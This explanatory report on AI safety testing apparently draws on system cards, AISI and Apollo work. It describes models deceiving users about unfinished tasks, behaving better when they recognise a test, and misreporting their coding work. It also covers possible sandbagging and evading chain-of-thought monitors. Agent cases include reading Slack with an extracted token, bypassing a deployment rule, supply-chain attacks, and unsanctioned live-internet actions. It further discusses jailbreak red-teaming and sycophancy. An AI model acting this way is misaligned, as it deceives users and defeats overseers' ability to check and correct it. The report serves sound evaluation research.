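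Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, asks how well a clean result, meaning no harmful responses, distinguishes a model from one that is twice as safe. With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from a model with a 0.5% harm rate as from one with a 1% rate, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%. A clean result on a test this size is therefore good evidence about common harms, though it provides almost none about rare ones.

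Adding prompts is an inefficient way to deal with this. Kaur's alternative is a test that dangerous models usually fail and safe ones usually pass. In her hypothetical example, skilled attackers get harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed attempt is then as informative as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts for a harm with a rate of one in a thousand. Nobody knows these percentages for a real team of attackers, so the advantage is hard to quantify.

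### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that trials are independent, but often they aren't. If a tester runs ten prompts 30 times each, and the result depends entirely on the prompt, the 300 runs count as only ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines developers' published results at or near zero. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of between 5 and 30 attempts succeeded, so neither developer's count can be used directly as n. A 0% reported without a count might be a small number rounded down.

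The test also has to resemble real use. Three million ordinary conversations would show very little about what happens when someone spends a week looking for a weakness. A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Graders miss failures too. OpenAI's monitor for deceptive answers caught 84% of the known cases in a validation set. If a grader catches 84% of failures and misses the rest at random, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.84n), or from 1% to 1.2% for 300 trials. But if the grader can't recognise a particular kind of failure at all, no number of clean results can limit how often that failure might occur. People also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions, the narrowest covering only harmful answers and the broadest also covering gibberish and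 any answer that isn't a refusal.

Developers can also undermine the rule by retesting until they get the result they want. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and after each failed test the developer applies a patch that doesn't work and runs another 300 trials. Each set of 300 trials has about a 5% chance of having no failures. After ten sets, there is about a 40% chance that at least one had no failures, and the developer may present that set as proof that the patch worked.

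Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a way to decide when to stop testing that avoids this problem. They estimate the chance that the next run will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen. The classic estimate, published by I. J. Good in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 12 kinds of failure have each occurred exactly once in 1,000 runs, the chance of a new kind on the next run is about 1.2%.

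That estimate works when the number of runs is fixed in advance. Li and colleagues developed an upper bound on the probability of a new kind of failure that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until the bound is low enough. They tried it on records of real coding agents and adapted it for imperfect graders and for test tasks that differ from real ones. The bound does not measure how severe a failure would be, and a very unlikely one could still be catastrophic.

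### Setting the alarm below the danger level

Models improve between tests, so a developer that waits for a score at the dangerous level may find out too late. If an ability doubles every d months and the developer tests every t months, the ability can grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) between tests. With a doubling time of four months and tests three months apart, that factor is 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, so the developer needs to act when a model reaches about 60% of the dangerous level. If the danger starts at a time horizon of 40 hours, the developer should act at about 24. If the response takes another month to put in place, the ability has four months to grow, and the developer should act at 50% of the dangerous level, or 20 hours.

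The doubling time is uncertain. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking doubled every eight months, and it later cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A developer relying on the eight-month figure would have set its alarm at 77% of the dangerous level. At the revised rate, a model just below that alarm would be about 20% past the dangerous level by the next test. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised trend as well.

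Poor elicitation can matter more than the schedule. For the most capable models, AISI's estimate of the hacking time horizon (at an 80% success rate) rose from about 2 hours to 14 when it raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million. A developer that tests with the smaller budget, while attackers use the larger one, underestimates the horizon by a factor of seven. To compensate, it would have to set its alarm at 8.5% of the dangerous level instead of 60%. Paying for the longer runs is much better than working with so large a margin.

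When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. This was about 1.2 times GPT-5's, within the safety margin of 1.5 times in METR's GPT-5 evaluation. But the confidence interval extended to almost six hours, well outside that margin. METR therefore also relied on its judgement that nothing important had changed in the model's design, its training incentives or what it had access to.

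### Tests that stop being useful

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI's standard test of whether a model refuses forbidden requests was saturated. OpenAI added a harder set of longer conversations that resembled real use. On the new set, GPT-5's fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the exploitative answers to be of low severity. A saturated test could easily have missed both declines.

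AISI has the same problem when it tests hacking. The longest task in its time-horizon suite would take a person 12 hours, and AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, removing the limit pushes success rates so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps the results comparable, but they understate what the models can do. Longer tasks would solve this, but they are expensive to run. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person an hour takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions.

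A score can also be misleading because of contamination, which means that the model saw the answers in training or found them online during the test. When OpenAI let models browse during one of its biology tests, it blocked a list of websites, used a classifier to look for cheating and had people review the flagged attempts. Contamination is worse in a test of refusals, where it makes the model look safer than it is, than in a test of dangerous abilities, where it makes the model look more dangerous and so errs on the side of caution.

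The usual replacement is fresh material, such as the software flaws OpenAI collected after Astra's training data ended. Unpublished questions also help, though models come to score near the maximum on those too. Once models beat experts on written questions, testers learn more from giving models complete pieces of work, or from running trials with people, such as the one with 153 novices.

Developers can use real conversations to test a model's everyday conduct. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes replaying ChatGPT traffic, with identifying details removed, to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers tested the method on several GPT-5-series launches, and for GPT-5.4 they made their predictions without seeing the outcomes. The traffic came only from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and the researchers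 filtered it further, so their estimates may not hold for other users. The method also cannot detect failures too rare to appear in the replayed sample. If a developer replayed a million conversations and never saw a particular failure, then by the rule of three it could still occur up to 3,000 times a week in a service handling a billion conversations a week.

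## Testing whether the model stays honest and within its instructions

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do when told to try. For example, AISI told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to take control of the research systems in a simulated company, and both succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The result doesn't show whether either model would break into a network that nobody had asked it to attack. To find out, testers have to measure the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice.

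A model's propensities are harder to test than its capabilities. A model can't break into a hardened network by luck, so a single success shows that it has the skill. Even a thousand honest answers, however, are weak evidence of how it will behave in a situation the testers didn't think of. More effort on a hacking test brings the score closer to the model's real maximum, but more pressure on an honesty test changes the behaviour being tested. A tester who keeps pushing until the model lies therefore learns that it can lie, but not how often it does. A model also can't fake a skill it lacks, but it can behave well for as long as it believes someone is checking.

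### GPT-5's deception tests

OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. By this definition, a model is deceptive if it claims to have run a check it never ran, but not if it is honestly mistaken about a date. To test gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI gave it tasks that it could not properly complete but could easily claim to have completed.

In the coding test, each task had an obstacle the model could not overcome, such as missing hardware, no network access or far too much work. In the browsing test, the researchers disabled the model's tools or made them return errors. In a third test, they removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. An honest model would report that it couldn't finish the task or that there was no chart.

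| Test | Deceptive responses, gpt-5-thinking | Deceptive responses, o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 17% | 47% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 11% | 61% |
| Questions about missing images | 9% | 87% |

The improvement is large, and in coding it held for 10 of the 11 types of obstacle. A fourth test, AbstentionBench, consists of questions that nobody could answer properly, for example because they leave out essential information. gpt-5-thinking declined to answer 53% of them, compared with 44% for o3.

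The much smaller gain on AbstentionBench may be more informative. The first three tests closely resemble the training in which OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure, whereas AbstentionBench came from outside researchers. GPT-5 may have learned to admit failure in the situations it was trained on more than it learned to be candid in general, though AbstentionBench's questions may also just be harder.

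### What the remaining rates mean for users

OpenAI picked tasks with obstacles, so the 17% doesn't measure how often GPT-5's coding answers are deceptive overall. If one coding task in a hundred is impossible, a user would get a false report on about one task in 600. But a user who runs into an impossible task has roughly a one in six chance of being misled about it, and may build on work that doesn't exist if they don't check.

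OpenAI also ran a monitor over the chains of thought in a large set of conversations representative of real traffic. The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final gpt-5-thinking. At 2.1%, someone who gets 20 replies a day would receive about three flagged ones a week. Some of the flagged problems were minor. In the one category where GPT-5 did worse than o3, it left out citations that its instructions required, often because it had no relevant source to cite.

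The monitor misses some deceptive answers and flags some honest ones. On the validation set, it caught 84% of the deceptive answers, and 81% of its flags were correct. If both figures held in real traffic, the true rate of deception would be 2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84, or about 2.0%, because the false alarms and the misses nearly cancel out. However, the share of correct flags depends on how common deception is. If deception was more common in the validation set than in real traffic, a larger share of the live flags were false alarms and the true rate was lower. On the other hand, the true rate would be higher if some deception left no trace in the chain of thought, because the monitor would miss it.

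### Models that recognise a test

METR and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, both examined GPT-5 before its release. Apollo found deceptive actions in roughly 4% of its runs, compared with about 8% for o3. Both also saw signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR found passages in the chain of thought where GPT-5 worked out that it was probably in an evaluation, and sometimes what sort of organisation had set the task. Apollo saw more evaluation awareness in GPT-5 than in earlier models, and in some of its tests GPT-5 deceived less often when it had recognised the test.

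In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published joint research on whether training can stop models from acting covertly. During one experimental OpenAI training run, the share of test runs in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found that models took fewer covert actions when they were made more aware of being evaluated, and more when they were made less aware.

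OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra card that Apollo tested a near-final version of the model for three days. Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When prompts explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. Apollo declined to treat these low rates as substantial evidence that the model was well aligned, because of its evaluation awareness and the short testing period.

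Some arithmetic shows how far awareness could distort such a result. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share a of runs and always behaves well in those. If its real rate of misconduct is r, testers will measure:

m = (1 − a) × r

The real rate is therefore m ÷ (1 − a). If a is 50%, the real rate is double the measured one, and if a is 95%, it is 20 times as high. Doubling Astra's 0.17% gives 0.34%, still far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 36%. Awareness alone could hide a rate of 36% only if Astra recognised the test in about 99.5% of runs. That seems unlikely but possible, since Apollo could count only the awareness that Astra put into words.

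OpenAI tries to distinguish models that only mention being tested from models that act on that knowledge. It uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases where a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. The distinction is useful, but OpenAI relies on another model to make it by reading the first model's chain of thought, and concedes that this can't establish what caused the behaviour.

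### Tests built from real usage

Testers can make evaluations harder for a model to recognise by building them from real work. *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI piloted its method of replaying ChatGPT traffic as a release check for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. GPT-5.4 wrote new final replies to recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI labelled the replies automatically. The labels covered forbidden content and deceptive habits that OpenAI had found in earlier models, such as using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

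OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy before any filters, so about one in 2,100 would not. But people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and OpenAI can't faithfully rebuild every setting in which a model works. It uses the method mainly to detect large increases in bad behaviour. The method also replaces only the last reply, so it misses problems that develop over a long exchange.

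Agents are harder to replay because their actions have consequences that the test has to imitate. For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. A monitor then looked for serious misconduct, defined as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In one case, Astra was asked to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a deployment script to get past a rule that allowed only code from the main branch to go live. Minor flags also fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, but Astra searched for credentials more often than its predecessor.

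The replays resembled the original work closely but not perfectly. OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of original and replayed work, and the judge mistook Astra's replay for the original 42.6% of the time. If the two were indistinguishable, the rate would be 50%. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, so something in the replays still revealed that they were tests. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, which is fairly good evidence that awareness expressed in the reasoning doesn't explain the improvement.

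### Looking inside the model and watching it after release

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes. They collect activations from cases where the model does and doesn't treat a situation as a test, and look for a pattern that separates the two. They can then search for that pattern in new runs, or suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently. When Anthropic suppressed such a pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

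Monitoring a model's activations has the advantage of not depending on what the model writes down. But researchers need clear examples to find the relevant pattern, and a pattern learned from obvious tests may not appear in subtle ones. Suppressing the pattern can also disturb other parts of the model's processing, so a resulting change in behaviour doesn't always show how the model really behaves. Outside evaluators usually can't use these methods because they don't have access to the network itself. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading chains of thought, but for now it is more a research direction than a working replacement.

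After release, the model has no test to recognise because the users and their files are real. OpenAI has extended its internal monitoring of Astra's tool use to outside customers, but any harm at that stage falls on a customer or a bystander. Staff also have to sort through many alerts and find the ones that matter quickly enough to intervene. If serious flags were as common among customers as in the Codex replays, a million tasks would produce about 630 of them.

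### How well Astra respects limits

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote new tests of whether a model stays within limits even when those limits keep it from finishing a task. OpenAI ran the tests without the released product's safeguards. The figures for the first three tests below come from the maximum reasoning setting.

| Conduct | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Defies an automatic reviewer that has refused a command | 5% | 0% |
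| Looks for a way around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted honeypot during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Causes an unwanted outcome in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with a policy on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% for how often GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target, probably because it covers other reasoning settings.

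OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training had finished, so the model can't have been trained on them. It also hadn't trained Astra on honeypots of this kind, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The results are therefore better evidence of a general improvement than GPT-5's deception scores were. Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on honesty tests much like those used for GPT-5. Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra and was ten times as likely not to mention that its search tool was unavailable.

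But the zeros apply only to a narrow range of situations. The honeypot test involved only two planted services, and six days after publishing the card, OpenAI amended it to stress that the absence of failures there doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. The 19% of barriers that Astra tried to get past is a better indication of how it treats limits in ordinary work. Those barriers were mostly low-stakes ones, such as an access-denied error.

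The last two rows concern asking permission. OpenAI trained Astra to follow a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes but made little difference to Astra's, which was already low. But in scenarios that OpenAI had deliberately made confusing, it reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%. The rate of data leaks was a little over 4% with or without the policy.

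### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI got a much worse result from the same model. Before the release, AISI put Astra into simulations of difficult hacking tests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other models simulated the network, so Astra could not reach any real system. OpenAI's cyber filters were off.

In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews.

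The Astra card gives a lower figure for AISI's evaluation, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI may have changed the set-up or its counting method between the two figures, so the comparison between models is more useful than either percentage. But that comparison reflects skill as well as willingness, because a model has to be good at hacking to complete a supply-chain attack. Some of the rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra may come from attempts that a weaker model would have failed to complete.

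When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. Anyone deploying an agent should therefore spell out its limits, although an agent that attacks strangers' software unless told not to has a serious defect. In a subset of runs chosen because violations were more likely, Astra's reasoning covered what was in scope every time, yet it still often broke the rules, so ignorance of them doesn't explain the behaviour.

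Astra tried to get permission first in 81% of cases, according to the card, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement. In 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, including some cases where its own reasoning had identified them as automated. Asking is an improvement only if the model waits for a person to answer. Developers can have their software return a refusal whenever no person is available, since "use your best judgement" may lead the model to approve its own request.

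AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt, the results would be much weaker evidence about how it would treat real systems. Awareness could therefore make a model look worse than it is in these tests, the reverse of the problem in Apollo's. But a model that attacks only when it believes its surroundings are simulated could still attack a real system by mistake. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped.

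AISI disclosed that models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during its own testing, in 10 of 122 runs of a single hacking challenge. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Astra was not involved, so the incident doesn't establish how Astra would behave, but it shows that current models will take unsanctioned actions outside a simulation. AISI has since published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 did so.

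More reassuringly, AISI's other test found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being prompted to. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, was still weak at staying within its authorisation.

### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

Much of this testing relies on the model's chain of thought, which is a poorer guide for Astra than for its predecessors. Astra tends to write less before it acts, and its reasoning contains evidence of misconduct less often. It can also control the content of its reasoning much better than earlier models could. When OpenAI's researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. They found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so OpenAI expects that misconduct requiring a lot of thought would still leave traces. Monitors did considerably better when they had access to the model's actions as well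 as its reasoning.

This weakens some of Astra's favorable results more than others. The honeypot result is less affected because OpenAI could check what the model did. In the Codex replays, the monitor judged misconduct by reading the chain of thought, so a model that writes down less of its reasoning could be flagged less often without behaving any better. Counts of evaluation awareness have the same weakness, including the count OpenAI used to choose which tasks to exclude from its second comparison.

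Deliberate underperformance is the hardest behavior to detect, because it looks much like ordinary failure. OpenAI wrote in the card that if Astra tried it covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as being very worried that Astra was already underperforming on safety-related tasks it disliked. His suspicion is not a finding, but he is well placed to have it, and OpenAI's tests can't rule it out.

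OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that a model's underlying alignment is the main protection against this kind of harm, with monitoring as an additional layer, and that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. This argument is partly circular, because some of the evidence for better alignment came from the monitoring that had become less reliable. The tests that scored Astra's actions are better evidence for it, but AISI's simulations also scored actions and are evidence against it.

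OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. If later models continued the trend, it expected to soon lose much of its confidence that its current systems could detect many kinds of misconduct. It wrote that it would not accept further decline past a certain limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not give the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra already was to it.

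## Testing safeguards and everyday harms

Safeguards reduce the harm from a model's dangerous abilities but don't remove those abilities, so developers need to test the model both without safeguards and with them. The first test shows how much damage the model could do if someone stole it or got past its protections, and the second shows how often it still gives dangerous help.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies published only one of these results, and used four models of the time to show why both matter. The researchers had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions about hazardous chemistry that were too mild to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied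 with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%, a difference the knowledge test alone would not have shown. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it scored only 45% on knowledge, so it would have revealed less if its safeguards had failed.

The results of a test run with safeguards on can become outdated as soon as an attacker finds a new technique or an engineer edits a filter. Developers therefore have to keep repeating the test after release, even if the model stays the same.

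### GPT-5's protections against biological misuse

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology, so the company needed strong safeguards before release. It planned for novices who might use the model to make a known biological threat, and for experts who might use it to work faster or achieve more.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weaponisation and to withhold detailed, usable instructions on high-risk "dual-use" biology, meaning work that could serve either vaccine research or a weapon. The model may still explain the general science.

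Two automated monitors check users' messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answers. The first, a fast classifier, passes anything about biology to the second, a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see it. OpenAI also scans conversations for people trying to create a biological threat. Specialists review suspicious accounts, and the company bans offenders and may report extreme cases to the police.

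OpenAI published separate test results for the training and the monitors:

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Hard prompts from attackers with biology-related PhDs | 92.1% safe answers (o3: 82.9%) |
| Training | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 95.7% safe answers (o3: 89.9%) |
| Topic classifier | Biology and other conversations | Caught 96.0% of biology; 73.7% of flags correct |
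| Reasoning monitor | Borderline cases and past failures | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content; 64.7% of flags correct |

More than a third of the reasoning monitor's flags were wrong on these hard cases. OpenAI accepted this to catch more of the dangerous content, so some legitimate biologists will not have received answers they should have.

Training failed on 7.9% of the hardest prompts. The two monitors together catch about 80% of dangerous content (0.960 × 0.838) and miss about 20%. If the layers fail independently, a dangerous answer reaches the user on roughly 1.5% of these prompts. But an attack that gets past one language model may well get past another, and if the same attacks get past every layer, the figure could be as high as 7.9%.

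Even a 1.5% success rate is high if an attacker can keep trying. Ten independent attempts would have a 14% chance of at least one success, and a hundred would have a 79% chance. The account bans are essential because they limit the number of attempts.

OpenAI reused the monitors from ChatGPT agent and did not test them again with GPT-5. A short rerun would have been worthwhile because the monitors now had to judge a different model's answers.

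### What outside attackers found

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get forbidden content out of a model. OpenAI worried most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on many different requests, because making a weapon would take many answers over weeks or months.

OpenAI hired 19 people with PhDs in biological fields to attack GPT-5 for ten days. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks in about 380 combined hours. OpenAI judged that only three had produced specific information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three.

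Gray Swan, a security company, ran a larger exercise on its public platform. Participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 successful jailbreaks, just under 1%. These fell into six types, and OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two were grading errors. With no misses in 58 jailbreaks, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the monitor's miss rate. But if examples of the same type succeed or fail together, OpenAI effectively had only six trials, and the upper bound is about 39%.

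FAR.AI, the research organisation that published *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, spent 80 hours attacking the model. It found a possible way past the whole system, but this made the model's answers much worse. OpenAI gave AISI more help, including access to the monitor's design and chain of thought. AISI found several jailbreaks that defeated the model's refusals without degrading its answers, though the monitor flagged the results. One jailbreak got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card.

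OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many alerts and eventually lost their account. This argument is convincing for an attacker who uses ChatGPT directly, but weaker for one who reaches the model through another company's app, because OpenAI may not know which of the app's users is responsible. OpenAI introduced an identifier that app developers can use to tell it which end user sent a request, but using the identifier was optional at first, and OpenAI would recommend it only after repeated harmful requests.

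### Measuring robustness

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce forbidden content. The rate means little unless testers also report the attackers' skill, time and knowledge of the defences. The hours of expert work needed per success can be more useful, because a developer can compare them with how long a real attacker might persist.

Jailbreak tests saturate too. GPT-5's reasoning model gave safe answers at least 99.5% of the time on StrongReject, a test that adds known jailbreaks to forbidden requests. Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced StrongReject with simulated attackers that adapt during a conversation, and it now reports the model's worst-case success rate.

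Scores also depend heavily on the version of the test. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the August version of GPT-5's fast model between 92.6% and 96.7% on StrongReject, depending on the topic. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave the same version 68.3%. The test or its grading had presumably become stricter, so the two documents give very different impressions of the same model's robustness.

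OpenAI has strengthened its defences since GPT-5. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that check the model's activations for signs of hacking misuse. For Astra, it improved how its safeguards account for earlier conversations, which makes it harder to collect dangerous information in harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI measured it in its own tests, and AISI's work on GPT-5 showed that a well-informed outside team can find weaknesses a developer has missed.

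### Judging the answer instead of the request

Older models learned to refuse according to how a request sounded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two questions to o3 that asked for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. o3 answered the neutral-sounding one in full and refused the more suspicious-sounding one. One of these responses was a mistake, and which one depends on whether the details are dangerous.

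OpenAI trained GPT-5 with "safe-completions", a method that judges the answer. During reinforcement learning, graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

For example, a complete but clearly dangerous answer might score 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe overview that suggests where to get qualified help might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the graders added the two scores instead, the dangerous answer would score as high as a perfectly safe but useless one. Multiplying them gives the dangerous answer no reward but still rewards the model for helping as far as it safely can. On the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

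If someone says in a request that they intend to hurt people, OpenAI's policy is to refuse them even general information that it would give to others.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5's reasoning model with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on ambiguous requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. But the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in whether they used safe-completions. In that comparison, safe-completions improved safety on ambiguous requests. Safety on malicious requests stayed about the same overall but declined slightly for requests about illegal activity.

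On 620 biology prompts, the smaller safe-completion model was more helpful than its counterpart but no safer. GPT-5 was both more helpful and safer than o3. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe answer, graders rated the harm moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3. Some of GPT-5's advantage in biology probably came from changes other than safe-completion training, since that training didn't make the smaller model safer.

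Later research has not settled on a single approach. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but tries to make the refusals more constructive. Whatever the method, testers should measure needless refusals alongside dangerous answers, because a developer can improve either score by making the other worse. OpenAI says Astra improved on both.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

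A model can also harm users who have no bad intentions. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the model began to praise almost any idea, and users reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans. This tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice is called sycophancy.

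OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

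Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's general abilities and behaviour on fixed sets of prompts. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, mostly covering malicious users and high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old version. The results on the fixed prompts generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

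OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Expert testers, who spent time talking with the model, came closest to finding the problem. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

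OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers rather than these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was particularly unlikely to reveal the fault because it relied partly on the same user ratings that had helped to cause it. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the test too.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

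Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared the later one to a good engineering report on a service outage.

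### Gains and losses in GPT-5

GPT-5, released a little over three months later, was the first major test of these promises. On OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, the fast model scored 0.052, 64% below GPT-4o's 0.145, and the reasoning model scored 0.040. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar scores, so the drop in sycophancy in live traffic is better evidence that users would notice a difference.

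The fast model also gave 44% fewer answers with a major factual error than GPT-4o. It handled requests about illegal activity better, and OpenAI credits safe-completions for this improvement.

Despite these gains, GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI pointed out that o4-mini performed similarly on the hate speech, but that is a poor defence, since GPT-4o users were still getting a model that was worse in this respect. OpenAI released GPT-5 anyway and promised improvements, particularly in these two categories.

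It delivered on one of them. Between the versions of 15 August and 3 October, the share of safe answers rose from 78.5% to 91.0% on sexual exploitation, but only from 78.0% to 79.1% on threatening hate speech. A promise to fix something after release would be more useful with a target and a date.

### Tests for distress and dependence

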